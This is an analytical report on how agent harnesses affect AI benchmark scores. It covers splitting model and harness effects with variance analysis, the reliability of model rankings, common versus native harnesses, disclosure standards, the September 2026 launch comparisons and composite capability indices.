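Arjmandi's results show how an average can hide such differences. With Opus 4.8, the native harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 repository tasks and led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, the two nearly cancel:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2.

A difference this large between the two kinds of task would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the data, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. Other results are evidence against the explanation. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the next.

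The instructions in a harness can make a large difference to scores, even on the same tasks. Xu and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 on the Autolab benchmark in a modified mini-SWE-agent and 0.21 in Pi. *Beyond Final Scores* takes its 36 tasks from Autolab, but a newer Kimi model's score varied by only 0.055 across the harnesses it tested. This may be entirely because the two studies used different harnesses. But only one of Xu and colleagues' harnesses included an instruction to keep improving the solution, whereas every agent in *Beyond Final Scores* had to save its work after each round and keep a journal of its experiments. That shared instruction may have kept agents working in all the harnesses, and so removed much of the difference in scores.

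## How can the model's share of a score be separated from the harness's?

Running one model in several harnesses shows how much its score can change, but not whether a gap between two agents comes from their models or their harnesses. To find that out, an evaluator can run every combination of several models and several harnesses on the same tasks. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, then splits the variation in the scores into parts, including one due to the models and one due to the harnesses.

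### The parts of a score

Each score in such a grid is a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise.

In symbols,

y_mhr = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr,

where y_mhr is the score of model m in harness h on run r, and μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α_m is the distance between μ and the model's own average over all harnesses. The harness effect β_h is the distance between μ and the harness's average over all models. If a harness helped every model equally, μ, α_m and β_h would add up to the pair's average score. The interaction γ_mh is the amount by which the pair's real average differs from that sum.

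The noise term ε_mhr is the difference between one run's score and the average for that model-harness pair. Measuring it takes at least two runs of each pair, because with only one run the noise can't be distinguished from the interaction between model and harness.

The variance of each part is the average of its square over all runs. If every model is run with every harness the same number of times, the four variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

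### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scores of leading models of similar strength often vary at least as much with the harness as with the model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. Their experiment includes the two harnesses described earlier, Full, which has self-checks, and Improved, which does not. A third, Minimal, keeps the whole history in the prompt, lists every tool and does not retry failed tool calls. Each score is the percentage of tasks passed, averaged over two runs of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

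| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Harness variance | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The harness variance of a model measures how much its score changes across harnesses. GLM-5.1 averages 58.17, and its three scores differ from that by −5.67, −1.67 and +7.33, so its harness variance is

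(5.67² + 1.67² + 7.33²) / 3 ≈ 29.56.

The model variance of a harness works the same way along a row. The models average 53.17 in Minimal, and the differences are −0.67, +1.83 and −1.17:

(0.67² + 1.83² + 1.17²) / 3 ≈ 1.72.

Harness variance averages 18.48 and model variance 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

The order of the models also changes with the harness. GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.1 in Minimal and Improved but loses to it in Full, so their order reverses between two of the three pairs of harnesses. The other two pairs of models also reverse twice each, for a total of six reversals in nine comparisons.

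Both averages include the interaction, as *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves for any complete grid. Applying the full formula to the two separate runs gives a variance of 16.67 for the harness effect, 0.56 for the model effect, 1.81 for the interaction and 0.17 for noise. The harness effect is 87% of the total. Most of the model variance of 2.37 is interaction, because the models' overall averages lie within two points of one another.

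### What the grid shows

The harness effect looks solid, because every model improves from Minimal to Improved and again from Improved to Full, by 8.5 to 13 points overall. The ratio of 7.8 is much weaker evidence, because it depends on which models and harnesses the experiment included.

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models for their nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). They built the harnesses to differ, and one of them, Minimal, lacks features that most coding harnesses have. A grid of similar models and dissimilar harnesses will nearly always show a large harness share. Without Minimal, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3.

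Adding or removing a model can change the ratio just as much. Yao and colleagues report general-task scores for ten models in Harness-Bench. Without Qwen3.8-27B, whose results are erratic, these scores give a ratio of harness variance to model variance of 0.32, so model variance is about three times harness variance. Also removing Gemma-4-31B, by far the weakest of the remaining nine, raises the ratio to 0.96, which means models and harnesses matter about equally.

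The small gaps between the models in Zhang and colleagues' study could also be due to chance. Eight of the nine gaps between models in the same harness are three points or less. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points for a single run, and somewhat less for the average of two runs.

If 13% of results flipped between runs, as Liu and Han found on hard tasks, rerun variation alone could explain the model variance. Three equally good models would then show an average model variance of about 2.2, close to the 2.37 observed. But the two runs in this experiment agree far more closely. The number of passes differs by at most one in all nine model-harness pairs. If 13% of results flipped, it would differ by about three on average, and nine such close matches would be very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues used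 the providers' default settings, which would not normally make runs so repeatable. The close agreement needs an explanation before anyone relies on the low noise figure.

The six reversals are also less striking than they sound, because six would occur 47% of the time if the models were equally good and luck decided their order in each harness. Six is the most that a grid of this size allows, since at least two of the three harnesses must agree on the order of any two models.

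The tasks are also a poor test of a claim about long tasks. Reviewers estimated that 91 of the 100 would take a developer less than an hour.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal, and they exclude short tasks and comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the others. They acknowledge that "comparable" has no independent definition, because the leaderboard used to choose the models mixes in the effects of harnesses. They also acknowledge that harness variance depends on how different the harnesses are, and that there is no agreed way to measure this.

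They say that a grid with more model variance than harness variance would count against the thesis, provided the tasks are long and the models comparable. That condition makes the thesis hard to refute, because if evaluators call models comparable only when their scores are close, model variance will be small almost by definition. The grid still shows that the harness can matter much more than the choice between similar models, and buyers are often choosing between similar models.

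*MedicalHarness* reports a much smaller harness share. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The harness effect and the interaction between model and harness together made up about a quarter of the variation in scores. The models were less evenly matched than Zhang and colleagues' three, and on some tasks the harness could make little difference. On tasks that involve working through large sets of clinical data, Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 0.01 or less in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw, Hermes and Codex. On questions about long patient histories, the same model scored 0.49 in ZeroClaw and 0.77 in Codex.

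### Leaderboards with missing pairs

A complete grid is expensive, and public leaderboards contain only the pairs that somebody chose to submit. In this invented example, nobody has run model B in harness 2:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 50% | ? |

If model and harness don't interact, harness 2 adds 10 points for every model, and B should score 60% with it. But the other three scores can't rule out that harness 2 happens to suit B, in which case B's true score could be 75%, ahead of A.

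The problem is worse if model A has run only in harness 1 and model B only in harness 2. A 20-point gap between them could come entirely from the models, entirely from the harnesses, or from both. This often happens when models are run in their native harnesses, and the only remedy is to run some of the same models in other harnesses.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, deal with missing pairs by assuming that there is no interaction. They give every model an ability θ_m, every harness an ability θ_s and every task a difficulty β_j, and calculate

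P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_m + θ_s − β_j))).

Their estimates from four coding benchmarks put the ability of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.33, Terminus 2 at −0.49 and a harness called ForgeCode at 0.77. On a task of difficulty 2.9, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 49% chance of success in Terminus 2 and 77% in ForgeCode.

The method predicts results well for new pairs of model and harness, as long as the data used to fit it include each of them in other pairs. For new pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Ge and colleagues found that it gave a success a higher probability than a failure 92.3% of the time. The figure was 83.9% using only each task's average pass rate, and 93.5% for a version fitted to all the data, including the pairs being predicted.

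This doesn't show that interactions are small. The models range from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so most predictions involve large differences in ability or difficulty. A reversal between two close models would hardly affect the result. Ge and colleagues also point out that the average model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 has run in only about three harnesses, so the data provide few tests of the formula. They warn that the assumption may fail as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

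The estimates of harness ability are less certain than those of model ability. Of the 72 harnesses, 46 appear only once, and those paired with a strong model tend to get high estimates. Some of the model's contribution may therefore be counted as the harness's. Claude Code's low estimate of −0.71 is better supported, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in several other harnesses than in Claude Code.

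Zhang and colleagues suggest this work as an outside test of their thesis, which would be in doubt if harness abilities consistently varied less than model abilities. The result again depends on which models and harnesses are included. Model abilities span 8.7 units across all the models, and harness abilities span 4.4 across all the harnesses. But the 15 strongest models span only 2.0 units, while the harnesses span 2.6 even without the weakest one.

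*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, separates the effects of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. Official entries on that leaderboard include five runs of every task under the default limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, so missing model-harness pairs are a bigger concern than variation between runs. Any estimate of the best harness for all models depends on assumptions about how the models that never ran in it would have scored. The highest estimates also tend to include some that are high by chance, especially among harnesses with few entries.

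The time limit can also account for part of a harness effect estimated this way, as it did when Buchanan and colleagues compared Codex CLI and Terminus 2.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also assumes no interaction between model and harness, but reaches the opposite result from Zhang and colleagues. After adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, it finds a 45-point gap between the best and worst models and a 9-point gap between the best and worst harnesses. Both results can be right, because models that differ by up to 45 points are far from comparable in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

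### When there is no single ranking of models

The gap between models A and B in harness h is

(α_A − α_B) + (γ_Ah − γ_Bh).

Only the second bracket, the interaction, changes from one harness to another. A small interaction can widen or narrow the gap between the models without changing which one leads. The order reverses in any harness where the second bracket has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude. Ge and colleagues' formula has no second bracket, so it ranks the models in the same order in every harness.

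Averaging scores over harnesses produces a ranking that depends on which harnesses are included. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, GPT-5.4 comes first when all three harnesses are averaged, ties with GLM-5.1 at 61.0% over Improved and Full, and comes second in Full alone. Each ranking compares the models on a particular set of harnesses, and none is the correct ranking of the models in general.

The top and bottom of a ranking can be stable across harnesses even when the middle isn't. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first in six of the seven harnesses, but six different models come second. Kimi-K3 ties for third place in OpenCode but beats only Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each model-harness pair ran only once.

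The best harness can differ from model to model without changing how the models rank. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models in four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2, with four runs each. The best harness depended on the model, and MiniMax scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still the strongest model overall. Liu and Han also found that the best harness varied by model. Each of their three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and there was a tie for first place on the remaining model.

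Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how far a ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new harnesses. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h)).

Reliability is M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h)) for a benchmark with t tasks and h harnesses. M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, T is the variance from the interaction between models and tasks, H is the variance from the interaction between models and harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × h) but not H/h. If H is as large as M and there are two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark has.

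Hardy and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking whole agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models. The scores are therefore a much better guide to choosing among those agents than to deciding which model is best. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

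These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses. The leaderboard for the USACO programming problems has 13 models, two harnesses and 14 model-harness pairs, so only one model ran in both harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely two harnesses would agree on the order of models, again on a scale from 0 to 1. For Online-Mind2Web the estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The leaderboard often includes one harness written for the benchmark and one general-purpose harness, so rankings may well be more stable between two mature coding harnesses.

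## Would one common harness make scores comparable?

Few evaluators can afford to run every model in every harness, so most choose one harness per model. They can put all the models in a common harness, put each in its developer's native harness, or search for the harness in which each model does best. The choice can decide which model comes first, as in this invented example:

| | Common harness | Native harness | Best harness found |
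|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 64% | 71% |
| Model B | 56% | 66% | 68% |

A common harness makes scores comparable, but only as a measure of how the models do in that harness. Model A leads by 4 points in the common harness, while model B leads by 2 when each model runs in its native harness. A leads by 3 once the evaluator has tried many harnesses for both. If the evaluator searches for a better harness only for B and leaves A in its native one, B leads 68% to 64%.

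### One harness for every model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should fix the prompts, memory format, tool interface, parser and environment, so that only the model changes. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. They compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air's speed, density and temperature constant to measure the effect of a wing's shape. Products such as Claude Code could still change freely, because the proposal covers only comparisons between models.

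Some leaderboards already use one common harness. Every score on the DeepSWE leaderboard comes from mini-SWE-agent, according to Harbor's page for the benchmark. Epoch AI says that timeouts count as failures on that leaderboard but provider errors don't. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that runs all models in its own minimal harness, "proximus", with a 20-hour limit per task.

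Scale AI's leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro also used a common harness, called SEAL. Zhang and colleagues report that the top six models there scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. The highest, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the range of the six SEAL scores, so comparing one model's Claude Code score with another's SEAL score would be misleading. But we can't tell from the SEAL scores alone whether the other five models would have gained as much from a different harness. The figures come from Morph, the maker of WarpGrep, and predate the repair of SWE-Bench Pro.

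A wind tunnel test at a single air speed can't show which of two wings is better in general, because the better wing at that speed may be worse at another. Harnesses can likewise suit particular models. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Meta says it trained its model Muse Spark 1.2 together with its coding harness, Muse Code, so that the two would work best as a pair. A minimal harness avoids favouring any developer's product, but it may still favour models that were trained extensively with a plain shell.

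It is also hard to give every model exactly the same harness. Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Google's interfaces each reject some tool definitions that the other accepts. An evaluator must either limit every tool to what all providers accept or write a separate version for each. Some smaller models can't produce tool calls in a provider's built-in format and have to write them as ordinary text. A strict parser will reject a call with a stray comma that a lenient one would repair.

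A common harness also changes over time. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. One report used the benchmark's official harness and the other used a custom one. The official harness had since received a new version label, so it was hard to tell which version the first report had used. Zhu and colleagues propose numbering versions of the whole framework. A leaderboard would then have to rerun older models after each major change or list their scores separately.

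### Each model in its native harness

On the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scores 30.0% in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 22.4% in Codex CLI. This is the right comparison for a laboratory choosing between the two products, because it would use each model in the harness listed. Developers also have good reason to make their own harness work well with their models, so a poor set-up is less likely to lower a score than if an outsider had chosen the harness.

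Others can reproduce such scores reasonably well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5 on the same benchmark, against 30.0% and 21.4% on the leaderboard. Both differences are smaller than the standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic ran Claude Code in its "bare" mode, which users have to switch on, so even this test didn't quite match the product in everyday use.

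A native comparison can't show how much of the 7.6-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol comes from the models. It also can't include a model whose developer ships no harness. Native harnesses change often, so a score needs the harness's version number. Anthropic's system card gives the mode but not the version.

Evaluators could report scores from both a common harness and each model's native harness. Pier, the software behind the DeepSWE leaderboard, can also run Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Scale AI's SWE-Atlas leaderboard already lists mini-SWE-agent results next to those from native harnesses, according to Tenten's developer blog post *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026). Running both roughly doubles the cost, but it shows how much each native harness adds to the score.

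### The best harness found for each model

Elicitation means searching for the set-up in which a model performs best. It matters most for safety decisions, where a score that is too low can hide a danger.

In a footnote to its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a new test of exploiting recent software flaws when limited to 300 turns, and 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits. The main table shows only the 5.5%. Astra's 39.0% is far ahead of both scores, but someone using the table to judge how dangerous Sol is would see only about half of its higher score. On another test, OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit and says this made little difference.

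Safeguards can also make a model score below its capability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. If the safeguards caused this gap, Fable's score accurately measures the product a buyer would get, but understates the underlying model's capability by about 5 points.

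Picking the best of several scores also tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose a model does equally well at five effort settings, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of the five will then be too high by an average of

1.16 × 2 ≈ 2.3 points.

OpenAI's table reports each model's highest score across effort levels, which may slightly inflate some of the scores. METR reduces this problem by choosing the harness on separate tasks.

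A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows when the search is complete. A model can do at least as well as its best score so far, but a better harness might still raise that score. Developers also usually know their own models best and spend more effort on them. This unequal effort makes the policy a poor way to rank models, but it is still the most useful policy for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

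### What to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "harness card", which describes the harness in seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a list of five fields: the benchmark, the harness, the inference settings, the cost and the failures. Their list describes the harness in less detail than the card but covers more of the rest of the run.

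| Information | Harness card | Five-field list |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task subset, grader version | no | yes |
| Harness version and system prompt | not listed by name | yes |
| Tools | list, format and error messages | list |
| Context limit, compaction, stored memory | yes | no |
| Retries, helper agents, self-checks | yes | no |
| Limits on steps and time | yes | yes |
| Environment | isolation, file and network access | exact container image |
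| Permissions and human approval | yes | no |
| Model settings, run date, how runs are combined | no | yes |
| Cost | no | tokens, tool calls, time and money |
| Failures | whether logs allow a later check | number of each kind |

Neither list mentions reasoning effort or the machine's memory and processor limits by name, although either can change a score by several points. For the container image, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept only a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents. A label such as "latest" isn't enough, because its owner can later attach it to a different image.

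They then checked how much of their list twelve well-known benchmark papers already disclose, scoring each field 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported any cost or a container digest. Only two of the twelve fully disclosed their inference settings.

The exact averages depend on debatable scoring decisions. For example, the original SWE-bench paper received a 0 for its harness because it tested models directly with a prompt, but the audit notes that another auditor could have marked that field "not applicable" and left it out of the average. One person scored every paper, in a single pass. The sample consists of papers that introduce benchmarks, not the announcements in which developers publish scores for new models.

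### What disclosure cannot fix

Full disclosure of two set-ups shows how they differ but not how much each difference affects scores. Zhang and colleagues' specifications for their Improved and Full harnesses differ in about a dozen settings, from retries to permission rules, but don't show which of these differences raised the scores. Measuring the harness effect still requires running each model in each harness, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least two of each.

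Disclosure also doesn't stop a developer from trying many harnesses and publishing the most flattering result, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Neither list includes the number of set-ups tried. Adding it would help honest developers explain their scores, but outsiders couldn't easily check the number.

Even with good documentation, some runs can't be repeated because the provider has since replaced the model. A well-documented run can also have a bad grader.

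### The September 2026 launches

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released models in the first days of September 2026. Marie (2026) warned in the newsletter article *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the companies' tables seemed to make Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for coding agents, with Fable 5.1 far behind. That impression comes mainly from DeepSWE v1.1. The scores below come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page, OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's system card.

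| | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 score | 75.4% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Harness | not on the model page | not named | not named |
| Reasoning effort | maximum | whichever scored highest | maximum |
| Runs per task | not on the model page | not given | 5 |
| Standard error | not on the model page | not given | not given |
| Cost of the runs | not on the model page | not given | not given |
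| Terminal-Bench score | 88.8% (version 2.1) | 57.9% (version 4.0) | 55.8% (version 4.0) |

Tenten, citing a methods document that Meta published separately, reports that Meta ran Muse Spark in mini-SWE-agent and took its competitors' scores from the public DeepSWE leaderboard. Tenten also reports that at launch, users could not yet select the maximum effort setting that produced the 75.4% score.

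Anthropic disclosed much more about Terminal-Bench 4.0 than about DeepSWE. It ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at maximum effort, 15 times per task, and gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. It also says that the 37.3% it quotes for GPT-5.6 Sol was scored in the Codex CLI harness.

The tables mix scores from different sources. OpenAI's 67.4% for Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE matches Anthropic's own figure. But OpenAI's 44.5% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 matches the public leaderboard, while Anthropic's own runs gave 42.0%. OpenAI's table showed 42.0% when Marie recorded it on 5 September, so OpenAI may have changed the figure since. Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores, but points out that a new model may be carefully tuned while its competitors get older or less favourable results.

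The same benchmark name can also cover different tests. Opus 5 scores 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables, and 50.3% in Meta's. For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI says it used the official settings for Claude models, while Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading.

OpenAI and Anthropic prompted their models differently on FrontierCode, a set of 150 coding tasks. The grader fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is useful. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files. The instruction resembles one that Codex uses, and OpenAI says it did not optimize it for the test. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced unwanted edits by Fable 5.1, but reported the score without it. Astra's lead on the larger version of the benchmark, 64.5% to 63.6%, could easily come from this difference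 in prompts.

The 1.3-point gap between Muse Spark and Astra on DeepSWE is too small to rank them. If each model ran every task four times, and results flipped between runs at the 13% rate Liu and Han found on hard tasks, rerun variation alone would give the gap a standard error of about 1.7 points. Muse Spark's lead over Opus 5, which scored 74.0% on the public leaderboard, is also too small to rank those two. They ran in the same harness, if Tenten's account is right, so a common harness isn't enough to rank models whose scores are this close.

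Fable 5.1's DeepSWE score is 6.7 points below Astra's, or about four of those standard errors, so rerun variation probably doesn't explain the gap. The model, the harness or the grader could. Anthropic reviewed failed runs and found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected, some of them more rigorous than the task required. It didn't say how many it found. Wrongly rejected solutions on about eight of the 113 tasks would account for the whole gap.

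The score is also weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is worse at coding in general. On FrontierSWE v2, whose maker ran every model in the same harness, Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1, Opus 5 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.32. But Opus 5 and Sol are only a point apart on the DeepSWE leaderboard, which also uses a common harness. The gap between two models can therefore depend heavily on the tasks, even when each benchmark keeps its harness fixed.

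Muse Spark's 88.8% on Terminal-Bench can't be compared with the other two scores, because it comes from version 2.1 of the benchmark. Other models' results can't be used to convert scores between versions either, because the models' relative performance changes. Sol beats Opus 5 by 2.1 points on version 2.1 in Meta's table, but trails it by 15.3 points on version 4.0 in OpenAI's.

Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on version 4.0 is about the size of Fable's standard error, and Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, scored 3 points above Astra. These results don't establish which developer has the stronger model. They do support the narrower claim that one product, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, passes many more of these tasks than another, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI. The 18.5-point gap between them is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how much each harness contributed.

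The DeepSWE score of Meta's Muse Spark rose from 55.0% in version 1.2 to 75.4% in version 1.3. The newer version also ran at a higher effort setting, which may explain part of the rise. The 20-point gain is still much larger than the usual harness effect on coding tasks, so most of it probably comes from the model.

Comparing the three new models directly on DeepSWE would not be very expensive. Running each model four times on each of the 113 tasks, in both mini-SWE-agent and its native harness, would take 2,712 runs. Runs in Conn's comparison of two other models on the same benchmark cost an average of $3.41. At that rate, the total would be about $9,250, although the new models' prices could change it considerably.

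## What do indices that combine many benchmarks show?

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by a large margin on FrontierSWE v2 and a tiny one on DeepSWE, so an overall comparison has to combine benchmarks. An index turns a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, either by taking a weighted average or by fitting a statistical model that puts AI models and benchmarks on the same scale.

### Weighted averages

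The company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine benchmarks in four categories, each worth 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these weights for version 5.0.1:

| Category | Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 5% |
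| | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (science problems) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (10% for accuracy, 5% for not guessing wrongly) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% |

The weights express a judgement about which work matters, and a different judgement can reverse the order of two models. In this invented example, the last two columns show the average under two sets of weights:

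| | Coding score | Office score | Coding 50%, office 50% | Coding 30%, office 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Model B | 55 | 62 | 58.5 | 59.9 |

Model A leads whenever coding has more than 44% of the weight. The correct weights depend on what the user needs, so no experiment can find them. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law and healthcare, weighted by how often each skill comes up in that field's work.

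The average also mixes different units. Most components are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts it to a fraction with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range 0 to 1. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. Reliably solving one more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds 0.15 points. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore counts as much as five more terminal tasks, because the company chose a range of 2,000 Elo points.

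Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and uses the same harness for every model on a given benchmark. It runs both terminal benchmarks in mini-SWE-agent, and AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode in its own harness, Stirrup. These four benchmarks make up 55% of the index. This keeps developers' own harnesses out of the comparison, but a model may score lower than it would in its native harness. If a model would score 10 points higher on both terminal benchmarks in its native harness, using those scores would raise its index value by 2.5 points.

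A weighted average works only if every model has a score on every test, and old tests stop separating new models. Artificial Analysis dropped the office benchmark GDPval-AA in version 5.0 of its index. For the hard subset of CritPt, it left out the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Changes like these make values from different versions incomparable, so the index is better suited to comparing current models than to tracking progress over several years.

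### A fitted scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method that can compare models that never took the same test. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, but applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

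In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and models A and C have no test in common:

| | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not run |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not run | 50% |

The older benchmark puts B 2 units above A, because 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 88%. The newer one puts C 1 unit above B by the same calculation. C is therefore 3 units above A, and the formula predicts scores of 95% for C on the older benchmark and 5% for A on the newer one.

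With real data the slopes are unknown too, so the fit has to estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which requires many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models near its difficulty, but worse at separating those far above or below it.

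The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add one number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5's capability at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are a convention, like 0°C for the freezing point of water, so they don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

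Using one number per model also hides specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A fitted index also weights benchmarks implicitly. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would have about twice the influence on the index.

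### METR's and Anthropic's indices

METR's index, the MCI, comes from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which focuses on capabilities relevant to AI research and development. ECI is broader and also includes chess puzzles and creative writing. METR uses its own statistical model for the MCI, so the same score on the two indices need not mean the same thing.

Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's software for its own index, the AECI, and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index is part of a debate about how to slow AI development if safety work falls behind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026),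 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

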